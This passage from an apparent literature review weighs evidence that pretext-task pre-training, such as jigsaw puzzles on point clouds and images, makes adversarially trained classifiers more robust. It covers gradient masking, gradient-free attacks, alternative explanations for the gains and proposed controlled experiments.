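Sun and colleagues compared every setting with the same baseline run, so the 14 gains are not independent confirmations. If that run had scored low by chance, all 14 gains would have been too large. This is unlikely, because the baselines' five-seed averages in the reruns were all within 0.3 points of the original runs. The two DGCNN settings that fell short both scored 61.8%, level with the baseline's five-seed average.

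The ranking of the settings is the best evidence that the pretext task matters. Four of the 14 settings use a jigsaw, and they took the top four places for both PointNet and DGCNN. Jigsaw settings also took the top three places for PCT, though by very small margins. If the task made no difference, four settings named in advance would have about a one in 1,000 chance of taking the top four places for a given network. Sun and colleagues did not single out the jigsaw in advance, but the chance that all the settings for any one of the three tasks would rank at the top is still only about one in 430.

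Selection matters even less for the image results. The 3.83-point gain that Chen and colleagues emphasise is the highest of six, and the average is 3.34. The baseline is a bigger concern because all six gains are measured against it and the paper reports only one result for it. If that result was a point below the baseline's usual level, all six gains are a point too high.

### Stronger attacks on the same networks

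Sun and colleagues tested their most robust pre-trained networks against several attacks they had not used in training. One was PGD with momentum. Another lowered the margin between the correct class's score and the highest other score, which avoids the vanishing gradients that cross-entropy can produce. Averaged over five seeds, pre-training raised accuracy under these attacks by 2.6 to 15.3 points on ModelNet40 and by 1.0 to 10.1 points on ScanObjectNN.

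The list also includes "Auto Attack", but Sun and colleagues ran only A-PGD, the part of AutoAttack that adjusts its own step size. They left out Square Attack, which needs no gradients. All the attacks that searched for the most damaging perturbation therefore relied on the network's gradients, and misleading gradients would make them all fail.

A year later, the same lead author reported in *PointDP* (Sun, Nie and colleagues, 2022) that they were misleading for DGCNN and PCT. The paper tested adversarially trained networks against SPSA and Nattack, two attacks that use only the network's outputs. SPSA estimates the gradient by comparing outputs for randomly perturbed inputs, and Nattack searches for a distribution of perturbations that tend to cause errors. The table gives accuracy in per cent on ModelNet40 with a budget of 0.05. "AutoAttack" again means A-PGD.

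| Attack | Uses gradients | PointNet | DGCNN | PCT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 87.8 | 90.6 | 89.7 |
| PGD | Yes | 52.1 | 67.4 | 51.3 |
| AutoAttack | Yes | 40.5 | 56.4 | 47.2 |
| SPSA | No | 56.7 | 7.8 | 11.4 |
| Nattack | No | 55.1 | 5.4 | 6.5 |

Attacks that don't use gradients should be weaker than attacks that do. They are weaker against PointNet, but far stronger against DGCNN and PCT. Even if these tests used only 128 objects, as the paper's slowest tests did, the standard error at 10% accuracy would be less than three points.

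*PointDP* attributes the failure to the step in which DGCNN and PCT find each point's nearest neighbours. The gradient shows how a point's current neighbours affect the loss, but not how the loss would change if a small movement gave the point different neighbours. PGD therefore misses perturbations that work by changing the neighbours, and so does adversarial training, which uses PGD to make its examples. PointNet doesn't have this problem because it has no neighbour search.

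It is unclear whether the attacked networks were pre-trained. Their PGD results exactly match those of the best pre-trained networks from 2021 for all three architectures. But *PointDP* labels the attacked networks as standard adversarial training, and their clean accuracies are almost the same as those of the baselines without pre-training. Either way, PGD had overestimated the robustness of DGCNN and PCT by 40 to 62 points, while the average gain from pre-training was less than two points.

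Despite these results, pre-trained networks might be more robust than their baselines under SPSA or Nattack, but there appears to be no published comparison. Without one, the results for DGCNN and PCT show only that pre-training improves resistance to attacks that use gradients, which is a much weaker claim than improved robustness.

The finding also reversed the earlier view of adversarial training on point clouds. In 2020, *On Adversarial Robustness of 3D Point Cloud Classification under Adaptive Attacks* called it the most effective and practical defence, partly because it resisted adaptive attacks. In *A Critical Revisit of Adversarial Robustness in 3D Point Cloud Recognition*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2023) describe hidden gradients as a major limitation of adversarial training.

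The evidence from images is less likely to depend on hidden gradients, because the standard image networks have no neighbour search and some of their results come from the full AutoAttack. Under that attack, for example, ACL kept its three-point lead over Fan and colleagues' label-trained encoder.

### Broader tests of later defences

Later work on point clouds has tested more kinds of attack but has not tested pre-training with a pretext task. *Benchmarking and Analyzing Robust Point Cloud Recognition* covers 11 attacks and eight networks. Its attacker makes every adversarial example on a separately trained PointNet, then tries it on the target network. Points can shift by up to 0.16, more than three times the limit Sun and colleagues used.

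The ranking compares outlier removal, reconstruction of the object's surface, hybrid training (adversarial training on a mixture of added, removed and shifted points), and a combination of all three. Average accuracy was 67.06% with no defence, 75.19% with outlier removal, 78.4% with reconstruction, 79.35% with hybrid training and 83.45% with all three.

These averages hide large differences between attacks. With DGCNN, hybrid training scored 81.40% under transferred PGD, where reconstruction scored 40.32% and outlier removal 18.00%. Under L3A, another attack that shifts points, hybrid training was the worst of the three, at 61.14% to reconstruction's 76.05%. A defence that one attack makes look excellent can therefore do poorly against another of the same kind. (For four of the eight networks, the hybrid-training results under two attacks are identical to those for reconstruction, to two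 decimal places, so some may be copying errors.)

The benchmark is broad, but its attacks are weak. Undefended networks still classified about two-thirds of the objects correctly, although a direct attack with a much smaller budget reduces the accuracy of such networks to almost zero. Even if the ranking had included pre-trained networks, it would not have shown how they perform against an attacker with full access.

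*PointDP* proposes a defence similar to De³, You and colleagues' defence for images. The *PointDP* defence adds noise to each cloud and restores it with a diffusion model, a network that removes noise in many small steps. Under adaptive attacks with a budget of 0.05, accuracy stayed at about 70% or higher on all six networks tested. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that this defence also relies on hidden gradients and that stronger attacks might break it.

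Lin, Yang and colleagues (2024) reported much lower accuracy for the same defence in *Improving Adversarial Robustness for 3D Point Cloud Recognition at Test-Time*. They attacked the features that guide the diffusion model, as *PointDP* had done. Accuracy with PointNet++, a successor to PointNet, was 38.9%, compared with 76.8% in the original paper. Clean accuracy was also about ten points lower, probably because they did not retrain the classifier on restored clouds, so the attack does not explain the whole difference.

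Their own method, purified self-training, keeps updating the classifier during testing. It restores each cloud, then trains the classifier using its most confident predictions as labels. An extra loss keeps the features close to those of the clean training data. This raised PointNet++'s accuracy from 38.9% to 64.2% under the same attack. However, the attacker used the classifier's original weights, so one who tracked the updates might do better.

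Some of the attacks in these tests were clearly ineffective. In one test with several attacks, PointNet++ with self-training correctly classified 91.5% of the objects altered by one attack, but only 75.0% of the clean ones. The two groups contained different objects, but such a large gap between random groups is unlikely to be due to chance. Lin and colleagues did not test pre-training with a pretext task either. Their method uses the classifier's own predictions as labels, so its success is little evidence that a jigsaw task helps before adversarial training.

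### A controlled test of the pretext task

To isolate the pretext task, an experiment would have to give every network the same adversarial fine-tuning and change only what comes before it. For the jigsaw, the most useful comparisons would be these:

| Before fine-tuning | What it would mean if this matched the jigsaw |
|---|---|
| Nothing | The jigsaw gives no benefit |
| More adversarial training, with the same total computation and a restart of the learning rate | Longer training explains the gain |
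| Scrambled objects with random cube labels | The extra updates explain the gain, not what the jigsaw teaches about shape |
| Ordinary classification without an attack | Learning to classify first works as well as the jigsaw |

The version with random labels is the most important. It would use the same inputs, loss and number of updates as the real jigsaw, but a network could not solve it by learning how the parts of an object fit together. If only the real jigsaw improved robustness, the gain would have to come from the content of the task.

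Each version should get the same number of attempts at tuning the learning rate and its schedule, on separate validation data. If the standard deviation between seeds is one point, each version would need about 16 runs for an 80% chance of detecting a one-point difference. Every run should include fresh pre-training.

Testing should combine gradient-based attacks with SPSA, Nattack and Square Attack, and count an object as correctly classified only if the model classifies it correctly under every attack. DGCNN and PCT would also need an adaptive attack that replaces the neighbour search with a smooth approximation when it computes gradients. PointNet is the best model to test first. It has no neighbour search to distort the attack's gradients, and because nearly every pretext task helped it, its gain is the most likely to have a cause other than the task.

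## Proposed explanations for the gain

Researchers have proposed several ways pre-training could make a network more robust. Sun and colleagues credit features that describe small parts of an object. Others point to the amount of training data, the level of detail a network relies on, or how much information about the attack its features retain. Each explanation fits some of the results, but none accounts for the gains on both point clouds and images, and most of the evidence is indirect.

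### Local features in point clouds

A point cloud has no colour or texture, so a small group of neighbouring points mainly shows how smooth the surface is there. Sun and colleagues argue that robust local features limit how far the effect of moved points travels towards the output. They use this to explain why DGCNN was the most robust network and why the jigsaw was usually the best pretext task. To solve a jigsaw, a network has to detect misplaced pieces and determine how they fit together. They suggest that rotation prediction and autoencoding depend more on overall shape.

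PointNet's max pooling limits the effect of losing a feature's highest value, but not the effect of adding an extreme one. If an attacker moves one point in a cloud of 1,024, only that point's own features change before pooling. Pooling keeps the highest value of each of 1,024 features, so each point supplies about one of them on average. Suppose the highest value of one feature is 0.9 and the next highest is 0.7. If the point that supplies 0.9 moves and its value drops to 0.1, the pooled value falls only to 0.7. If a different point moves instead and its value rises from 0.2 to 0.6, the pooled value stays at 0.9, but if it rises to 2.0, the pooled value also rises to 2.0.

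In DGCNN, the same move also affects every point that has the moved point among its 20 nearest neighbours. There are 20 such points on average, so one layer can alter the features of about 21 points. A second layer could extend this to about 441 and a third to the whole cloud, though overlapping neighbourhoods make the real numbers smaller. Each layer takes a maximum over neighbours, so the moved point has no effect on a feature if another neighbour has a higher value.

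PCT also learns local features, because Sun and colleagues begin it with two DGCNN-style layers. When one point is moved, the first attention layer passes the change to every point, by an amount that depends on the attention weights. With equal weights, the moved point makes up less than 0.1% of the mixture of features computed for each point, but it could make up most of a mixture if the weights concentrate on it.

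A moved point affects the fewest other points in PointNet, which was usually the least robust network under PGD. The explanation therefore works only if DGCNN makes the changes smaller while spreading them to more points. Sun and colleagues inferred this from robust accuracy rather than measuring it. Their main attack also moves all 1,024 points at once, so every point's features can change in all three networks.

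The spread should matter more when the attacker adds 100 points and leaves the original points unchanged. After ordinary training on ModelNet40, PointNet kept 78.6% accuracy under this attack, DGCNN 65.5% and PCT 52.6%, so the network with the least spread did best. After adversarial training, DGCNN was slightly ahead, with 85.3% to PointNet's 83.3%. That lead may not be real, because the attack relies on gradients and *PointDP* found that DGCNN's gradients are misleading. DGCNN's apparent robustness is therefore poor evidence that local features improve robustness.

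Local geometry may also be fragile. If 1,024 points lie on a sphere that fills the cube, a typical point's 20 nearest neighbours are within about 0.28 of it. An attacker with a budget of 0.05 can move two neighbours in opposite directions and change their relative position by 0.10 on each axis, which is large compared with the neighbourhood but small compared with an object two units wide. Local features could therefore reduce robustness to such attacks. They could still help when an attack moves a whole region in the same direction, because that leaves the differences between neighbours unchanged.

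PointNet's four best results on ModelNet40 all came from jigsaw pre-training, but the jigsaw can't have taught it the kind of local features that DGCNN learns, because PointNet never compares neighbouring points. It has to solve the puzzle from each point's position and a summary of the whole cloud. PointNet could learn features that respond to small regions of space, but these are local in a much weaker sense.

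The preliminary contrastive experiment is another test. Sun and colleagues class contrastive pre-training as global because a network could match two views by working out the rotation between them, without learning much about local shape. They describe no attack during this pre-training, so it is fairest to compare it with standard pre-training on the other tasks. The table shows DGCNN's robust accuracy in per cent, averaged over the versions of each task.

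| Dataset | No pre-training | Rotation | Autoencoding | Contrastive | Jigsaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelNet40 | 62.0 | 63.9 | 62.8 | 62.6 | 66.4 |
| ModelNet10 | 86.3 | 85.1 | 86.9 | 87.0 | 89.3 |
| ScanObjectNN | 30.9 | 32.6 | 35.8 | 34.7 | 34.6 |

The explanation fits the two collections of design models, where the jigsaw led clearly, but not the scanned objects. There, contrastive pre-training did as well as the jigsaw and autoencoding did better, although contrastive pre-training and autoencoding are both supposed to teach global features. The contrastive version that matches whole objects reached 36.6%, above both standard jigsaws. The version that matches individual points seems more local, but it never beat the whole-object version across the three networks and three datasets. These are single runs under PGD, so the small differences may be noise.

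*3D-ANC* (2025) suggests a different cause of weak robustness, overlap between the features of different classes. Its plots show this overlap in PointNet even for unaltered objects, and adversarial training reduces it only partly. If classes lie close together, a small perturbation can carry an object across the boundary, so pre-training might help by moving the classes apart. However, the plots reduce many features to two dimensions, which can create overlap that doesn't exist in the full feature space. Sun and colleagues' adversarially trained PointNet classified nearly 88% of clean ModelNet40 objects correctly, so its classes can't overlap very much.

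Fan and colleagues show similar plots for images, in which AdvCL separates the classes more clearly than other self-supervised methods do. However, AdvCL's lead over ACL almost disappeared after full adversarial fine-tuning, so better separation may matter mainly when the encoder stays frozen.

### The jigsaw on images

Image researchers usually associate local features with texture and global features with shape. Sun and colleagues cite evidence that relying more on shape makes image classifiers more robust, the reverse of their claim about point clouds. The jigsaw task's rankings seem consistent with this difference, since it was the best task on point clouds and the weakest in Chen and colleagues' image experiments.

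On images, the jigsaw came last only after adversarial pre-training, so the contrast with point clouds is less sharp than it looks. After standard pre-training and full adversarial fine-tuning, it was level with Rotation and slightly ahead of Selfie. When Chen and colleagues pre-trained with random noise and froze the early blocks, it was again close to Rotation and ahead of Selfie. With standard pre-training, then, the jigsaw tied with Rotation on images and led by 2.5 points for DGCNN on ModelNet40.

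Part of the remaining difference may arise because "local" means different things for images and point clouds. A small patch of a photograph shows colours and textures, which an attacker can alter without changing the object's outline, whereas a small patch of a point cloud is part of the outline. The image results therefore can neither support nor refute a claim about local geometry.

The two jigsaws also provide different amounts of information. In Noroozi and Favaro's image jigsaw, the label identifies one of about 1,000 orders, which is about 10 bits. On point clouds, the labels for all the points identify one of 27! possible arrangements of the cubes, or about 93 bits (fewer in practice, because many cubes are empty). Predicting one of 18 directions provides about four bits. The jigsaw might therefore do well on point clouds because the network gets more information from each object,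 whether or not that information concerns local structure.

Detailed feedback about the position of every point can't fully explain the gain, because autoencoding also provides it and barely helped DGCNN on ModelNet40, though it was the best standard task on ScanObjectNN. The form of the output could still matter in combination with the task itself.

### The amount of training data

Chen and colleagues motivated pre-training partly by the fact that robust classification needs more examples. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, prove this for a simple model with two classes, y = +1 and y = −1:

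$$x \sim \mathcal{N}(y\,\theta^*,\, \sigma^2 I), \qquad \|\theta^*\|_2=\sqrt{d}, \qquad \sigma \approx d^{1/4}$$

Here d is the number of values in the input. The squared entries of the class mean θ* average 1, so when d is large, the noise σ is much larger than the signal in any single value. A classifier succeeds by adding up the weak signals from many values. Its weights can be the average of the training examples, each multiplied by its label. With a suitable constant in σ, one training example is enough for 99% clean accuracy.

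An attacker exploits the errors in those weights. With n training examples, each weight has an error of about σ/√n. By moving every value by ε in the worst direction, the attacker can lower the classifier's score by about εdσ/√n, while the correct class contributes a score of about d. The classifier survives when

$$d > \varepsilon\, d\, \frac{d^{1/4}}{\sqrt{n}}, \qquad \text{that is,} \qquad n > \varepsilon^2\sqrt{d}$$

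up to constant factors. Schmidt and colleagues also prove that no learning method of any kind can do much better. For a fixed budget, the number of examples required grows with √d, which is about 55 for both a CIFAR-10 image and a cloud of 1,024 points.

The size of the gap depends on the data. In a second model, every value is either +1 or −1, so a classifier can undo a small perturbation by rounding each value, and it again needs only one example. The survey *It Is All About Data* (2023) also reports that the number of examples needed depends on the distribution of the data.

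CIFAR-10 shows signs of having too little training data for adversarial robustness. In Schmidt and colleagues' experiment, an adversarially trained network correctly classified almost all attacked training images but only 47% of attacked test images, compared with about 87% of clean test images.

Unlabelled examples can help make up for a shortage of labelled data. In the Gaussian model, a classifier trained on one labelled example can label new clean examples with 99% accuracy, and averaging these newly labelled examples gives much better weights. Chen and colleagues cite *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, by Carmon and colleagues (2019), as part of the evidence that extra unlabelled data helps in practice.

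But Chen and colleagues got their main gain without any extra images, and Sun and colleagues also pre-trained on the original datasets. The theorem makes these gains harder to explain, because its lower limit applies to every method that turns n examples into a classifier, including one that first pre-trains on those n examples. Pre-training without new data can help only if ordinary adversarial training makes poor use of the data it has. That could happen with real images, which have structure that the Gaussian model lacks and that a pretext task may help a network find.

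Chen and colleagues say their small gain from adding images agrees with the theory, but the theory doesn't predict how large the gain should be for a deep network. Jiang and colleagues' results support the theory better, since Selfie pre-training helped far more when only 1% of the images had labels. A shortage of labels may therefore explain why the benefit varies, but not why pre-training helps when every image is labeled.

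### Fine detail in images

Any image is a sum of waves of different frequencies. Low frequencies carry broad areas of light and dark, and high frequencies carry edges, fine texture and noise. Adversarial perturbations of natural images tend to lie in the medium and high frequencies, so a network that depends on fine detail may be easier to fool.

*Improving Adversarial Robustness of Masked Autoencoders via Test-time Frequency-domain Prompting* (Huang, Dong and colleagues, 2023) uses this to explain differences between pre-training methods. It compares five versions of the same vision transformer, all fine-tuned on clean ImageNet images. The masked autoencoder (MAE) was pre-trained to predict the raw pixels of hidden patches. BEiT and PeCo were pre-trained to predict codes that another network assigns to each patch, which are meant to capture its content more than its exact pixels. MoCoV3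 uses contrastive learning. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Pre-training | Clean | PGD, 0.5/255 | AutoAttack, 0.5/255 | PGD, 1/255 | AutoAttack, 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With labels | 81.8 | 26.2 | 6.1 | 8.8 | 0.1 |
| MoCoV3 | 83.1 | 32.1 | 7.8 | 11.9 | 0.4 |
| BEiT | 83.2 | 25.0 | 4.5 | 6.9 | 0.0 |
| PeCo | 84.5 | 31.2 | 3.9 | 13.1 | 0.1 |
| MAE | 83.6 | 14.3 | 1.6 | 1.9 | 0.0 |

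MAE was the weakest under PGD at both budgets. To find out why, Huang and colleagues kept only the low frequencies in test images, and MAE lost more accuracy than the other networks. They also computed how strongly each frequency affected the classification loss, and MAE was more sensitive to medium and high frequencies. They argue that predicting exact pixels makes a network learn details it doesn't need for recognising an object.

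Both tests show that MAE relies more on detail, but they don't show that the pixel target causes the weakness. Huang and colleagues also changed the target directly. They kept the pixel loss and added a second loss that uses another pre-trained network to compare the features of the original and reconstructed patches. Accuracy under PGD at 1/255 rose from 1.9% to 9.3%, and under AutoAttack from 0.0% to 2.3%. This is better evidence that the pixel target matters, but the improvement could come from what the other network had already learned. BEiT and PeCo also get their targets from another network.

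Fine-tuning is another possible cause. The attack disturbed MAE's last three layers much more than those of BEiT and PeCo. Huang and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning changes these layers more in MAE because MAE starts further from the final task. They also note that MAE often uses larger learning rates for its pre-trained layers.

A follow-up experiment added learned patterns to each image at test time to fill the vulnerable frequencies. Accuracy at 1/255 rose from 1.9% to 69.3% under PGD but only from 0.0% to 15.9% under AutoAttack, so most of the apparent gain came from PGD missing adversarial examples that AutoAttack found. Patterns restricted to low and medium frequencies left AutoAttack accuracy at 0.0%, which fits the frequency explanation.

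Fan and colleagues reached what looks like the opposite conclusion with AdvCL, which includes a high-frequency copy of each image as an extra contrastive view. They reasoned that high frequencies help ordinary classification and are also where attackers concentrate. To make the copy, they convert a 32-pixel-wide CIFAR-10 image into frequencies and delete every wave with fewer than eight cycles across the image. With a frozen ResNet-18 encoder and a budget of 8/255, the results under PGD were:

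| Extra view | Robust accuracy (%) | Clean accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50.19 | 80.17 |
| Low frequencies | 49.51 | 79.83 |
| Low and high frequencies | 50.03 | 80.14 |
| High frequencies | 50.45 | 80.85 |

The benefit of the high-frequency view is 0.26 points, too small to support a general claim about frequency without repeated runs.

Both findings could hold even if that benefit were real. Huang and colleagues trained their networks without attacks, so the training did not penalize the use of fragile details. AdvCL trains the encoder to produce similar features for the high-frequency copy and an attacked image, which could teach it to use details that survive the attack.

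"High frequency" also means different things in the two papers. For their test-time patterns, Huang and colleagues set the boundary at an eighth of the image size, or 28 cycles across a typical 224-pixel image. AdvCL's 32-pixel images can't contain waves that fine, so everything in its high-frequency view would count as low frequency in the ImageNet experiment, measured relative to the size of the object.

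Reliance on fine detail also seems to be a poor predictor of how well a network does after adversarial fine-tuning. In Xu and colleagues' ImageNet experiments, a plain masked autoencoder was a better starting point than pre-training with labels. This reverses the order in Huang and colleagues' results, though with a smaller transformer. Adversarial fine-tuning may remove the dependence on fragile details.

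### Mutual information

Mutual information measures, in bits, how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. MIMIR penalises it between the attacked image x + δ and the encoder's output z, and Xu and colleagues offer a theoretical argument for doing so. Take a classifier F that learned from clean images. It should misread many attacked images but correctly label the decoder's clean reconstruction, x_re. If p_e is the probability that F gives the two images different labels, a successful defence should make p_e large. Xu and colleagues prove that

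$$H(F(x+\delta)) - H_b(p_e) - p_e\log_2(C-1) \;\le\; I(x+\delta,\, z)$$

where I is mutual information, C is the number of classes, H is the entropy of the labels that F gives to attacked images, and H_b(p_e) is the entropy of a yes-or-no event with probability p_e. The proof relies on two facts. Processing a signal can't add information about its source, and two labels that usually match must share a certain amount of information.

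With ten equally common labels, the left side is 3.32 bits when p_e is 0, 0.74 bits when it is 0.5, and zero when it is 0.9. If the encoder's output shared less than 0.74 bits with the attacked image, F would have to give different labels more than half the time.

An autoencoder needs far more than 3.32 bits to rebuild an image. Above 3.32 bits, the inequality holds for every value of p_e, so it doesn't constrain a working autoencoder. A high p_e also doesn't prove robustness, because an encoder that retained nothing would produce labels unrelated to the image, and with ten equally common classes these would differ 90% of the time.

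Xu and colleagues also derive an approximate upper bound, H(F(x + δ)) − 2p_e. The derivation assumes that F's label for the attacked image shares as much information with the reconstruction as the whole attacked image shares with z. But one of ten labels can carry at most 3.32 bits, so this assumption also fails for any encoder that retains enough information to rebuild the image.

Their more intuitive argument holds up better. If the image and the perturbation are independent, they write, then

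$$I(x+\delta, z) = I(x, z) + I(\delta, z)$$

The reconstruction loss keeps information about the image x high, so lowering the total must remove information about the perturbation δ. The left side can, however, be larger than the right. If x and δ are independent coin flips (0 or 1) and z is their sum, the left side is 1.5 bits, while the two terms on the right are 0.5 bits each and sum to 1. The conclusion still holds, because the total limits how much information z can contain about δ once it retains a given amount about x. But this argument assumes that x and δ are independent, and they aren't under PGD, which computes each perturbation from the image. Xu and colleagues say the assumption suits perturbations that are the same for every image, but MIMIR doesn't train on those.

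The experiments give the penalty some support. On CIFAR-10, with a very small transformer, a plain masked autoencoder led to 42.31% accuracy under PGD after adversarial fine-tuning. Attacking the autoencoder's input raised this to 46.28%, and adding the penalty raised it to 47.60%, so the attack contributed about three times as much as the penalty. Xu and colleagues tried six combinations of penalty weight and estimator, and only two did better than no penalty. The heaviest weight, with the estimator they eventually chose, lowered accuracy to 43.17%.

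On ImageNet, the penalty raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 36.90% to 38.16% when both versions had two-step adversarial fine-tuning. The gain is probably real, but it doesn't confirm the mechanism. The penalty uses a substitute for mutual information that measures how strongly two quantities depend on each other, and any mild restriction on the features might have a similar effect. Xu and colleagues show that this measure falls during pre-training, but it covers the whole attacked image, so the fall doesn't show a loss of information about the perturbation in particular.

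*Learning Adversarially Robust Representations via Worst-Case Mutual Information Maximization* (2020) appears to take the opposite approach, seeking features that keep as much information as possible under the worst allowed perturbation. It reports a link between this property and the robustness of a classifier built on those features, though not enough to produce strongly robust models. The two aims are compatible if a network can keep information about the object and discard information about the attack, but the total amount of mutual information doesn't show how much of each it keeps.

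### Experiments that would separate the explanations

The claim about local features needs a direct test. Researchers could move one point at a time by 0.05, in random and worst-case directions, and record how much the features change at each layer and after pooling, repeating this for the same network with jigsaw pre-training, rotation pre-training and no pre-training. If Sun and colleagues are right, jigsaw pre-training should reduce the change after pooling, and the networks with the smallest changes should do best under gradient-free attacks. If the reduction is equally large in PointNet, which doesn't compare neighbouring points, then that comparison isn't necessary for the effect.

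The other explanation for the jigsaw results is that detailed feedback matters. Swapping the answer formats between point clouds and images would test this. One network would choose among 1,000 fixed arrangements of a whole point cloud, and another would label every tile of a scrambled image. If the explanation is right, the jigsaw should lose its lead on point clouds and gain one on images.

The main test of the data explanation is to compare pre-training on the fine-tuning images with pre-training on an equal number of new ones. If a shortage of examples limits robustness, the new images should help more, and the gap between robust accuracy on training and test images should narrow. If the fine-tuning images work equally well, pre-training probably helps the network make better use of them.

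Researchers could test the frequency explanation with a masked autoencoder, which needs no second network to supply the targets. They would train one version to predict ordinary pixels and another to predict the same pixels with the high frequencies filtered out. They would then fine-tune each version with and without attacks, using identical learning rates. If the filtered targets helped only in fine-tuning without attacks, reliance on detail would explain why undefended networks are weak but not why pre-training before adversarial training helps.

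Researchers could test the mutual-information argument by freezing encoders trained with and without the penalty, then training one small network to recover the perturbation from the features and another to recover the clean image. If the argument is right, the penalty should make the perturbation harder to recover without making the image much harder to recover. A control penalty that only limits the size of the features would show whether the effect depends on mutual information.
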